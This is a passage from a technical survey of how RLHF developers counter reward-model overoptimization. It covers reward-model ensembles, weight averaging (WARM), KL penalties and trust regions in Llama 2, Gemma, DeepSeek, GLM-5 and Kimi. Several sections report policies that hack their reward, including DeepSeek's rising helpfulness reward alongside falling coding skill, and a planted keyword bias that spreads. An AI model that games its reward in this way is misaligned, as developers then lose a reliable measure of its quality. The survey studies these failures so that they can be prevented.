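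Coste and colleagues found WCO and UWO easy to tune, since WCO needs no coefficient and UWO worked with most values of λ, but they never changed their reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a UWO baseline with three members failed, which suggests that the settings may not carry over.

Much of the work has to be repeated whenever the preference data is refreshed. On Anthropic's roughly weekly cycle, a single reward model would need about 52 training runs a year, and a five-member ensemble about 260. The fine-tuning estimate shows that these runs take little compute, but someone has to test each new member. The Cambridge experiment showed that checking accuracy on held-out comparisons is not a sufficient test.

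The KL penalty has engineering pitfalls of its own. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare ways of writing it into training code. In the standard PPO version, the strength with which the penalty pushes a response's probability back toward the reference is proportional to

log(π/π_ref)

GRPO puts a different estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss, and the corresponding strength is

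1 − π_ref/π

The two nearly agree when the policy and the reference give a response similar probabilities. If the policy makes it 100 times as likely as the reference does, the first gives 4.6 and the second, GRPO's version, gives only 0.99. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, they give −4.6 and −99. GRPO's version therefore only weakly restrains a policy that has made a rare response much more likely, and can cause very large updates when the policy has made a response much less likely.

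A third version puts the plain log-ratio into the loss and differentiates it. Liu and colleagues show that this fails because the reference policy drops out of the gradient. The term looks like a KL penalty in the code, but its average effect is zero and it adds only noise. They recommend using either the standard PPO version or half the square of the log-ratio as a loss. These two have the same expected gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

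Errors like these are easy to miss, but a developer can fix them once in shared code, whereas the developer has to revisit an ensemble whenever its members change.

### Cheaper ways to estimate doubt

Researchers have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble without running five separate models. The table compares the cost of scoring a response with each approach.

| Approach | Full forward passes | Extra memory while scoring |
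|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | 5 | Four more models |
| Five LoRA members on one model | 5 | Five sets of small matrices |
| One shared encoder with several heads | 1 | Almost none |
| Several experts merged after training | 1 | None |
| One model that predicts a range of scores | 1 | Almost none |
| One model with an error predictor | 1, plus a smaller network | The smaller network |

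A LoRA ensemble, such as Zhai and colleagues', saves memory but little computation. Its members share the base model's weights, but each member's LoRA matrices change the model's internal activations, so each needs its own forward pass. Sharing an encoder (every layer except the last) among all members saves both memory and computation, because the encoder runs once and each member only adds a final layer that turns the same activations into a score.

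Ahmed and colleagues tested a shared encoder with three heads, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Their policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the three heads performed much like three separate reward models and clearly better than a single reward model. The heads also needed only one epoch of reward-model training, compared with three for each separate model.

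This is encouraging, but Coste and colleagues found that three members did noticeably worse than four, so the full ensemble in this test was probably not at its best. Google's results on separate pretraining and the weak link that Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error also count against sharing an encoder. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the summarization task may explain the weak link, since their test used more open-ended questions. Fu and Xue report that Zhang and colleagues had earlier found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that differ only in their heads.

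Fu and Xue merge the ensemble members instead. They copy parts of one model into eight experts, train them on preference data and then combine them into a model of the original size. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for a four-member ensemble, and scoring was as fast as with an ordinary model. For Gemma 3, Google averaged the weights of separately trained reward models, which also leaves only one model to run.

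GPT-4.1 nano then compared the resulting policies. The best merged version beat the WCO ensemble's policy in 28.3% of comparisons and lost 11.5%, with ties in the rest. Against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. Another merged version, with fewer experts active during training, lost to the mean-reward policy more often than it won. At about 1.1 billion parameters, merging roughly matches an ensemble while using a quarter of the compute for scoring.

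Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network, without preference labels, to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the policy. They subtract the network's prediction error, which is large for unusual responses, from the reward model's score.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the error penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. The method was fairly easy to tune, since penalty weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave final accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0% after they put the reward and penalty on the same scale.

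On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model's choices at n = 512 were right 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%. Most of the benefit here came from staying close to what the policy usually writes, which a KL penalty also encourages. The method therefore probably shares the KL penalty's weakness against bad answers the policy already gives often.

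Pan and colleagues have one reward model predict a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They then widen or narrow the ranges using held-out examples until a chosen share of the true scores falls inside, a technique called conformal prediction. During GRPO, a response with a wide range gets less weight. If S is the variance that reflects real differences in quality within the group and U is the uncertainty variance for one response, the weight is

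S/(S + U)

A response whose U is nine times S keeps a tenth of its influence.

They illustrate the need for this with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A bad response, which is long and repetitive, scores 20, and a good one scores 8. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the bad response an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15. Down-weighting the bad response would reinforce it less, but the good one would still score just below the mean.

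Pan and colleagues compared the ranges with other uncertainty estimates on three preference datasets. For each method, they kept the half of the test examples on which it was most confident and measured how much of the variation in true scores its predictions explained. Their method explained 54%, 79% and 98.5%, compared with 39.5%, 63% and 88% for an ensemble. They left tests of online RLHF largely to future work. The guarantee that the ranges contain the true score assumes that new responses resemble the held-out examples, and an optimized policy breaks that assumption.

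In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only what predicts human preferences. With Llama3-8B and GPT-4 as the judge, the policy trained with this reward model won 36.1% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts against the policy trained with a worst-case optimization (WCO) ensemble, and lost 21.6%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 49.4% and lost 12.9%.

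An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did better against the new method on harmlessness, where it won 27.3% of comparisons and lost 25.1%, than on helpfulness, where it won 12.1% and lost 63.1%. Ensembles had shown a similar split against the KL penalty. A further version of the method penalizes responses whose representations are far from those of the supervised model, and it beat the KL-penalized policy on both sets.

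### What remains of the cost argument

The compute required is a good reason not to pretrain several frontier models just to obtain diverse reward models, or to run several large judges that each write long explanations. The extra resources are also a serious objection to adding four policy-sized reward models to a GRPO run, which increases memory use by about 40% and time by perhaps a quarter. Ensembles have not shown enough of an advantage over a single larger reward model to justify that increase.

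The argument largely fails when the reward models are much smaller than the policy. At InstructGPT's sizes, an ensemble would have taken less compute and memory than the reference policy that the KL penalty required. Compute also can't explain why developers did not adopt a shared encoder with several heads, which takes almost no extra compute to run, although the evidence for this design comes from much smaller models than theirs. Ensembles of every size require work to keep several reward models comparable and tested as the data change, but none of these papers measures that work.

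## Several reward models in released systems: Llama 2 and Gemma 3

Meta and Google each trained more than one reward model for a released system, so cost did not stop them from doing so. Neither company combined the models pessimistically. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For Gemma 3, Google trained several reward models that all had the same purpose and merged them into one before scoring any responses.

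### Llama 2: one reward model for each objective

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its chat model, as it reports in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and for safety. These goals can conflict. For example, good instructions for making a bomb help the person who asked but are unsafe. Meta expected a single reward model to struggle with both goals, so it trained one for each.

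During PPO, only one of the two scores counts for any given response. If R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

R_c = R_s if the prompt is flagged or R_s < 0.15

R_c = R_h otherwise

Meta used the safety score as the reward on prompts it had flagged because they might draw out unsafe responses. On all other prompts, it used the safety score only when that score fell below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it.

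Suppose the policy writes two responses to an unflagged prompt. A detailed response scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and a guarded response scores 0.40 and 0.60. The detailed response gets a combined score of 0.10 and the guarded one gets 0.40, so training favours the guarded response. Taking the lower of the two scores would give the same result here, but not in every case:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2's rule | Minimum |
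|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, unflagged prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guarded, unflagged prompt | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slightly risky, unflagged prompt | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Refusal, flagged prompt | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The rule resembles a minimum because high helpfulness cannot make up for a very low safety score. However, it combines scores for two objectives, while WCO takes the minimum of several estimates of one objective. Llama 2's two models can therefore score a response differently without either being wrong. If the helpfulness model overrates long answers, a long, harmless answer still passes the safety threshold and keeps its inflated score.

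Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons, and it correctly predicted 62.8% of the preferences in the safety test set, compared with 64.5% for the safety model. Meta therefore had two almost equally accurate predictors of safety preferences, but its rule for combining their scores did not treat disagreement between them as a sign of error.

### Meta's KL penalty and its rounds of new data

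Before PPO, Meta passed the combined score through the logit function, log(R/(1 − R)), and rescaled the result, partly to balance it with the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Such rescaling normally gives the rewards a standard deviation of 1, in which case a KL divergence of 20 nats would reduce the reward by 0.2 standard deviations when β is 0.01 and by 0.1 when it is 0.005. Both coefficients are lower than the fixed ones that Ziegler and colleagues used with rescaled rewards.

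Meta also introduced the penalty late. It trained five successive versions of the chat model and used only rejection sampling until the fourth, after which it added PPO, with its KL penalty, on top. In rejection sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. This method has no KL coefficient, but the number of samples limits the drift. Always choosing the best of 10 responses moves a policy about 1.4 nats by the best-of-n formula, and choosing the best of 100 moves it about 3.6.

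Rejection sampling still damaged some abilities. The third version, which learned only from the second version's samples, was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations per run with a batch size of 512, and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At one response per prompt, each run produced roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses, a range that includes the point, at about 150,000 samples, where Anthropic's two preference models had begun to diverge. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest policy, so its runs lasted 18 to 37 hours, and the policy had little time to exploit a frozen reward model.

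Meta also collected new comparisons every week, much as Anthropic had done. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy produces responses unlike those in the training data, so it gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning.

To check for overoptimization, Meta trained another, more general reward model on public preference datasets and compared its scores with those of the reward models used in training. It saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. If so, an ensemble would have had little disagreement to penalize. But Meta had also mixed the same kind of public data into the reward models used in training, so the comparison could have missed errors learned from that data.

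Other evaluations suggest that Meta's reward models did overrate its policy. The reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a higher win rate against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. In a human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, or about 52% counting each tie as half a win. The prompts differed between these tests, so the gap is only a rough sign of overrating.

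### WARM: averaging parameters instead of scores

Google's approach, like an ensemble, starts with several estimates of a single objective. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned up to ten reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their parameters into a single network, called a weight-averaged reward model. This network takes no more time or memory to run than any one of its members. The developer still has to train every member, but does not have to give their scores a common zero point.

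Averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless one. The same function can be stored in many arrangements, because swapping two internal units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Two networks trained from scratch are therefore unlikely to store the same feature in the same place. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start from the same arrangement and usually stay close to it.

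The property that makes averaging work is called linear mode connectivity. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the parameters of two reward models, then for any mixing weight t between 0 and 1

accuracy of ((1−t)·φ₁ + t·φ₂) ≥ (1−t)·accuracy of φ₁ + t·accuracy of φ₂

Ramé and colleagues observed this for reward models trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. Developers therefore cannot merge separately pretrained models this way, although Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from ensembles of such models.

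The members can still differ in other ways. Ramé and colleagues trained them on the data in different orders, varied the learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and started them from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. Before fine-tuning, they trained the final scoring layer on its own so that a randomly initialized layer would not distort what the pretrained model had learned.

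For members that are close together, the averaged model gives nearly the same score as the mean of their scores. Let φ̄ be the average of the parameters and δ_i the difference between member i and that average. Then

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄)·δ_i

The differences δ_i sum to zero, so averaging both sides over the members leaves r(φ̄). To a first approximation, weight averaging therefore computes the ensemble's mean with little compute. The mean is the only one of the three rules that is not pessimistic.

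### Label noise and features that only some members learn

When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, averaging the weights of two reward models reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging their scores. The weight-averaged model was slightly less accurate on correctly labeled training examples but slightly more accurate on summaries from new policies, where both methods were right about 71% of the time.

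The paper explains the result with a simplified two-layer model, in which each member either learns a feature of the text or misses it. If m out of M members learn a feature, averaging their scores gives it a weight of m/M. Averaging their parameters gives it (m/M)², because the feature is scaled by m/M in both the layer that detects it and the layer that scores it. A wrong label that only one member memorized therefore has less influence than it would if the scores were averaged, while a feature that every member learned keeps its full weight.

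This partly resembles pessimism, but it treats undeserved praise and justified criticism alike. Suppose there are five members, and a feature adds five points to a response's score, or takes off five, in each member that learns it:

| Rule | One member adds 5 points | One member takes off 5 points | All five members add 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Weight averaging, simplified model | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5 |
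| WCO | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | −1 | −3 | 5 |

When one member overrates a response, weight averaging removes almost all of the error, nearly matching WCO. When only one member detects a real flaw, WCO uses that member's low score, which has almost no effect under weight averaging. None of the rules changes a score on which all five members agree.

### What WARM gained and what it gave up

Ramé and colleagues then used the averaged models to train policies. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, had labeled the comparisons of summaries and also judged the results. A policy trained against six averaged reward models beat the supervised policy in 99.8% of comparisons and a policy trained against the best single reward model in 79.4%. When the averaged model was used only for best-of-n selection, the summaries it selected beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons.

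These are large gains, but the judge was the same model that had supplied the training labels, so a bias in its preferences would have counted as quality in both training and evaluation. The only ensemble in the comparison had two members, because larger ones took too much compute. It used their mean score, so the experiment did not test a pessimistic rule. Averaging the weights of two models also did better than this ensemble, so the number of models does not explain the whole advantage of weight averaging.

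The experiments kept the KL penalty throughout, with a coefficient of 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for noisy ones. The best coefficient was lower with averaged reward models than with a single one, because the policy could move further from the reference before its quality fell. Weight averaging thus partly replaced the penalty, much as the Cambridge ensembles had done. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further than averaging six but did not raise the policy's peak quality.

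Miao and colleagues provide an independent comparison of WARM with pessimistic ensembles, because they tested their energy-loss method against both. With ties counted as half a win, the WARM policy won 27.5% of comparisons against the energy-loss method on helpfulness, 29% on harmlessness, 33% on AlpacaFarm and 40% on Reddit summaries. The table shows the average over these four sets for WARM and each of the other baselines.

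| Baseline | Average win rate against the energy-loss method |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 19.3% |
| Mean of five reward models | 27.1% |
| UWO | 31.9% |
| WCO | 32.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 32.1% |
| WARM | 32.4% |

The last four are nearly equal overall but differ a good deal on individual sets. WARM did better than the plain mean on all four sets and better than WCO on two. The comparison is again indirect, but it gives developers little reason to run five reward models during training when one averaged model, or one ordinary model with a KL penalty, does about as well.

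The averaged model returns a single number, so a developer can no longer penalize disagreement between the members by subtracting the variance of their scores or taking the minimum. A developer who kept the original members could still run them on a sample of responses to see where they disagree, but the reward used in training would not reflect that disagreement.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this loss and point to Google's earlier finding that a simple mean often performs about as well as rules that use disagreement. They also expect weight averaging to preserve any bias that all the members share, such as a preference for responses of a certain length.

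### A bias that every member learned

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a bias of this kind. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it would write either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers made a training pair from the best and worst. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

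Given two otherwise similar responses, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, because responses containing the keyword tended to be better in the training data. Since the cause is in the data, reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning are likely to learn the same preference.

Before PPO, 19% of the policy's responses mentioned AI. The researchers compared WARM with two other reward models designed to resist overoptimization. InfoRM is trained to discard information that does not predict preferences, and RRM is trained on extra examples meant to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

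| Reward model | Highest share of responses mentioning AI | Win rate reached against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

WARM spread the bias fastest, but it also improved the responses most. This fits the simplified model, in which weight averaging weakens features that only some members learn and leaves shared ones at full strength. In that model, averaging preserves a shared bias just as it preserves a shared, accurate judgment of quality. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance would probably have failed too, but Hahm and colleagues tested neither.

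A KL penalty offers little protection here either, because raising the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100% requires a KL distance of only about 1.6 nats.

Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models from elsewhere, and none prevented the bias from spreading. All four preferred responses without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. But under best-of-n, they selected more responses with the keyword as n grew, because those responses were better in other ways. An ensemble of different developers' models would therefore not have solved this problem.

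Repeated rounds of new comparisons, as Anthropic and Meta used, eventually reduced the bias. It still spread quickly in the first three rounds. By then almost every response mentioned AI, so both responses in a new pair usually contained the keyword, and the comparisons did less to reinforce the reward model's preference for it. The fifth round largely suppressed the bias, but the policy's quality also improved more slowly.

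The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and the keyword into their policy, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Even when just 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset consisted of pairs in which only the preferred response contained the keyword, best-of-n amplified the bias about as much as with the original data. When good and poor responses mentioned AI equally often, the bias did not grow.

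### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google used weight averaging in a released system the year after the WARM paper. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards for their reinforcement learning came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from the results of running code, and from known answers to mathematics problems. The section on this training does not give the number of averaged models or a KL coefficient, so readers cannot tell from it how much each defence contributed.

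The training method was an improved version of one that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, had developed at Google DeepMind and used for Gemma 1.1. It trains a policy to produce in one attempt what best-of-n sampling would have selected. Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n policy is also the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1/(n−1) and a reward that is approximately

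log(share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher)

Choosing the best of 16 responses, for example, corresponds to a β of about 0.07 on this scale.

This reward depends only on how a response ranks against the reference policy's responses. A response that beats 99% of them can gain at most 0.01 points, however far the reward model overrates it. This limits the damage from extreme scores, which Kwa and colleagues identified as the danger with an ordinary KL penalty. A response that falls from the 10th percentile to the 1st loses 2.3 points, so the method puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the policy less prone to exploit the reward model, though an error that moves bad responses up the ranking would still raise their reward.

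The practical version of BOND uses a minimum that is easy to mistake for WCO. It compares each new response with two others from a reference policy, and penalizes the new response by log 16 if it scores below the lower of the two. All three scores come from one reward model, so the minimum is across responses and doesn't show whether the reward model is reliable.

BOND also has a KL penalty, but its reference policy moves a little toward the current policy after every step, for instance by 2% of the difference between their parameters. The penalty therefore slows the policy's change without keeping it close to its starting point. Google does not specify in its description of Gemma 3 whether the improved version of BOND kept this design.

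In 2026 Google described Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Google may have continued to average reward models, but the section on instruction tuning in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention them.

Gemma 3's rewards for code and mathematics need no ensemble of preference models, because a program checks the result. Some developers now use only such checks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a program could check the answer to every prompt. The developers say this is why they trained no reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal.

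## DeepSeek, GLM-5 and Kimi: less learned reward, then no KL penalty

Gemma 3's training combined preference rewards with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. From 2025, developers of open-weight reasoning models used verifiable rewards for much more of their reinforcement learning, and several then dropped the KL penalty. The changes are related because the penalty was partly meant to keep responses close to the text on which a reward model's scores are meaningful, and a program that compares an answer with a known solution doesn't have that limit.

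### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards only at the end

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training of DeepSeek's first major reasoning model in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with GRPO, using rules to check mathematics answers, run code against tests and enforce a format. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would have required more compute and made training more complex.

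R1-Zero's KL coefficient was 0.001, the same figure as Anthropic's in 2022. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which weakens the penalty further. If training reached the ideal policy before each replacement, the first period would end at

π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(r/β)

and the second, which starts from π₁, at

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π₀·exp(2r/β)

If each period reached its ideal policy, the policy after k periods would be the ideal one for the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods, which would reduce the coefficient from 0.001 to about 0.00004. Real training does not reach the ideal policy in each period, but refreshing the reference still weakens the pull toward the original. Like the moving reference in BOND, a refreshed reference only slows the policy's movement away from where it started.

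DeepSeek also wanted R1 to be a pleasant assistant, so it trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one such run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems.

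DeepSeek, a leading developer, encountered overoptimization in its own training and dealt with it by limiting the number of steps. This is a form of early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found works much like a KL penalty. The last stage of training kept most of the earlier settings, so a very small KL penalty was probably also active when the reward hacking occurred.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: a corrected penalty, set by domain

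DeepSeek kept a KL term in its later model V3.2 but changed how it worked. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes instability from GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence, which Liu and colleagues also analyzed. The estimate for each token is x − 1 − log x, where x = π_ref/π. Its gradient is scaled by 1 − x, which becomes large and negative when the policy has made a token much less likely than the reference does.

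The correction multiplies the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the sample. Because this factor also changes during training, the gradient gains a second term. Apart from the factor itself, the total strength is

(1 − x) + (x − 1 − log x) = −log x = log(π/π_ref)

This is the strength in the standard PPO version of the penalty, which stays moderate for such tokens.

DeepSeek also found that the best KL penalty strength varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results. This fits the view that the penalty is most useful where the reward is least reliable, although a mathematics policy may also need to move further from its starting point.

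### How far a reasoning policy has to move

A bound that also appears in *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for training agents without a KL penalty, shows how little drift a higher success rate strictly requires. To raise the share of correct answers from p to q, a policy must move at least

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats from the reference. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 1.76 nats. With β = 0.001 and one point for a correct answer, that costs less than 0.002 points.

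Reasoning models move much further than this minimum because they also learn to write out long working, which the original model rarely did. Suppose the average drift is 0.05 nats per token and a response has 10,000 tokens. The total drift is 500 nats, so a penalty on the whole response at β = 0.001 subtracts 0.5 points, half the reward for a correct answer. The penalty then discourages long reasoning even if the model needs it to answer correctly.

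### The developers who dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes this argument more generally. The researchers considered the KL penalty unnecessary because a reasoning model's outputs can diverge a long way from the initial model's, so they removed it. Their reward was 1 for a correct mathematics answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model with about twice as many training steps. The researchers also changed the sampling, the clipping and the loss, and their published step-by-step comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty.

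Mistral AI removed the KL penalty for its reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the policy diverged substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and that the researchers considered the compute for a reference policy unjustified. The reference policy accounted for about a sixth of the operations in a GRPO step, by the earlier count. Extra compute, usually an objection to ensembles, was in this case a reason to drop the KL penalty.

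*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. Its developers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University started from an existing variant of GRPO and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". They report no comparison of training with and without the term.

One team did try training both with and without a KL penalty. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but led to lower reward overall than training without it, so they set its coefficient to zero. They report this result in one sentence, without figures.

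The trade-off resembles the one in older experiments, where a penalty prevented the worst outcomes but also limited the best ones. Ivison and colleagues could also avoid releasing a collapsed model by choosing among checkpoints. They ran most training for 500 steps, tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on an easier benchmark, and kept the best one. A late collapse would then waste compute but not affect the released model, which makes the reward lost to a penalty harder to accept.

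| Recipe | KL penalty toward a reference policy | Reward for tasks without a test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001, with a reference refreshed every 400 steps | Two reward models, in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Strength depends on the domain | A generative reward model with criteria for each prompt |
| DAPO and Magistral | None | None, because every task can be checked |
| Kimi K2 | Only toward the previous policy | The model's own comparisons against written criteria |
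| GLM-5 | Removed | Rules and two kinds of learned reward model |
| TMax | None | None, because every task can be checked |

### What Kimi K2's objective contains

Moonshot AI's Kimi models are a less clear case. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. K2 has no fixed reference policy, but its training objective still limits drift in another way.

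According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot samples several responses to each problem from the previous policy, π_old, and minimizes the average of

(r − r̄ − τ·log(π/π_old))²

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and τ is a positive constant. The squared term is zero when

π = π_old·exp((r − r̄)/τ)

This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with π_old as the reference, τ as the coefficient and r̄ as a rough substitute for the normalizing constant. If a quarter of the responses are correct, a correct response earns one point and τ is 1, the target probability is 2.1 times the old one for correct responses and 0.78 times the old one for incorrect responses.

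After each round, the updated policy becomes the new π_old. K2 therefore extends DeepSeek's practice of refreshing the reference to every round, so 100 complete rounds at τ = 1 would allow as much total drift as a fixed reference with β = 0.01. K2's objective penalizes drift within each round but not the total across rounds.

Moonshot's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Lambert reports that K3's training uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, and that Moonshot instead excludes tokens from the update when the logarithm of a probability ratio falls outside a set interval.

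### Limiting drift from the model that wrote the samples

GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax all have a limit of this kind. These newer limits are based on how far the policy being trained has drifted from the policy that generated the samples, whereas a KL penalty measures drift from the reference policy. Researchers call the permitted region around the sampling policy a trust region.

The two policies should be almost identical, because reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own responses. In large systems they differ even before an update, because developers use one program, designed for speed, to generate text and another to compute gradients. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same parameters.

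Small numerical differences can ruin a training run. *GLM-5* describes an attention mechanism that selects 2,048 earlier positions for each token. When the selection was nondeterministic, performance dropped drastically after only a few training steps. The developers switched to a slower, deterministic operation and froze the component that ranks positions. Ivison and colleagues greatly reduced similar differences by computing their model's final layer at higher precision.

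Long tool-use runs make this harder in two ways. First, tasks take very different amounts of time, so developers let generation continue while training updates the model. One response may then contain text from several versions of the model. GLM-5's developers record these versions and discard a response if the oldest is too far behind the current one.

Second, small differences accumulate over many tokens. If the training software gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampling software does, it makes a 1,000-token passage 2.7 times as likely and a 10,000-token passage about 22,000 times as likely. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls per task. They saw more instability once the model had taken more than 10 turns, and none in pilot experiments with fewer than five.

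PPO's clip already limits changes relative to the sampling policy, but it leaves a gap. Suppose a response did worse than average and contains a token that the training copy now considers 50 times as likely as the sampling copy did. PPO's formula keeps this token and multiplies its contribution to the gradient by 50. For agentic tasks, GLM-5's developers instead calculate

ratio = π/π_rollout

where π_rollout is the probability recorded during generation, and ignore the token if the ratio is either too high or too low. This also saves them from storing old versions of the policy to recalculate the probabilities.

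TMax's limit uses divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). DPPO estimates how far the distribution over next tokens has moved as if there were only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. The estimate is therefore the change in the sampled token's probability, and TMax's threshold is 0.1.

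The two rules can exclude different tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the ratio is 4 but the change is only 0.003. DPPO keeps this token, but a rule that allows only ratios between one half and 2 excludes it. GLM-5 uses that range when comparing its training and sampling software. If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is only 1.3, but the change of 0.15 exceeds DPPO's threshold. Lambert, who co-wrote TMax, explains that ratios are a noisy guide for rare tokens, which can have huge ratios with almost no effect on the model's behavior.

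In TMax's training curves, DPPO limited the collapse that occurred with GRPO. Sampling 32 responses per task instead of eight also made training more stable. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a coarser version of DPPO's safeguard. It excludes a whole response if the response scored below average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

Developers sometimes use a good deal more compute to gain stability. Wolfe, who writes a newsletter on language-model research, notes that GLM-5.2 moved from GRPO back to PPO, which needs an additional value network, to make long tasks more stable.

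None of these limits makes the reward more accurate. Suppose a token that begins an exploit has a probability of 1%, and each update multiplies that probability by 1.2. After 22 updates it is 55%. Each update has a ratio of 1.2 and changes the probability by less than 0.1, so the token passes both GLM-5's test and TMax's. A KL penalty toward the original model would grow as the exploit spread, but with a coefficient like DeepSeek's it would be far too small to matter.

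### The case for keeping a KL term

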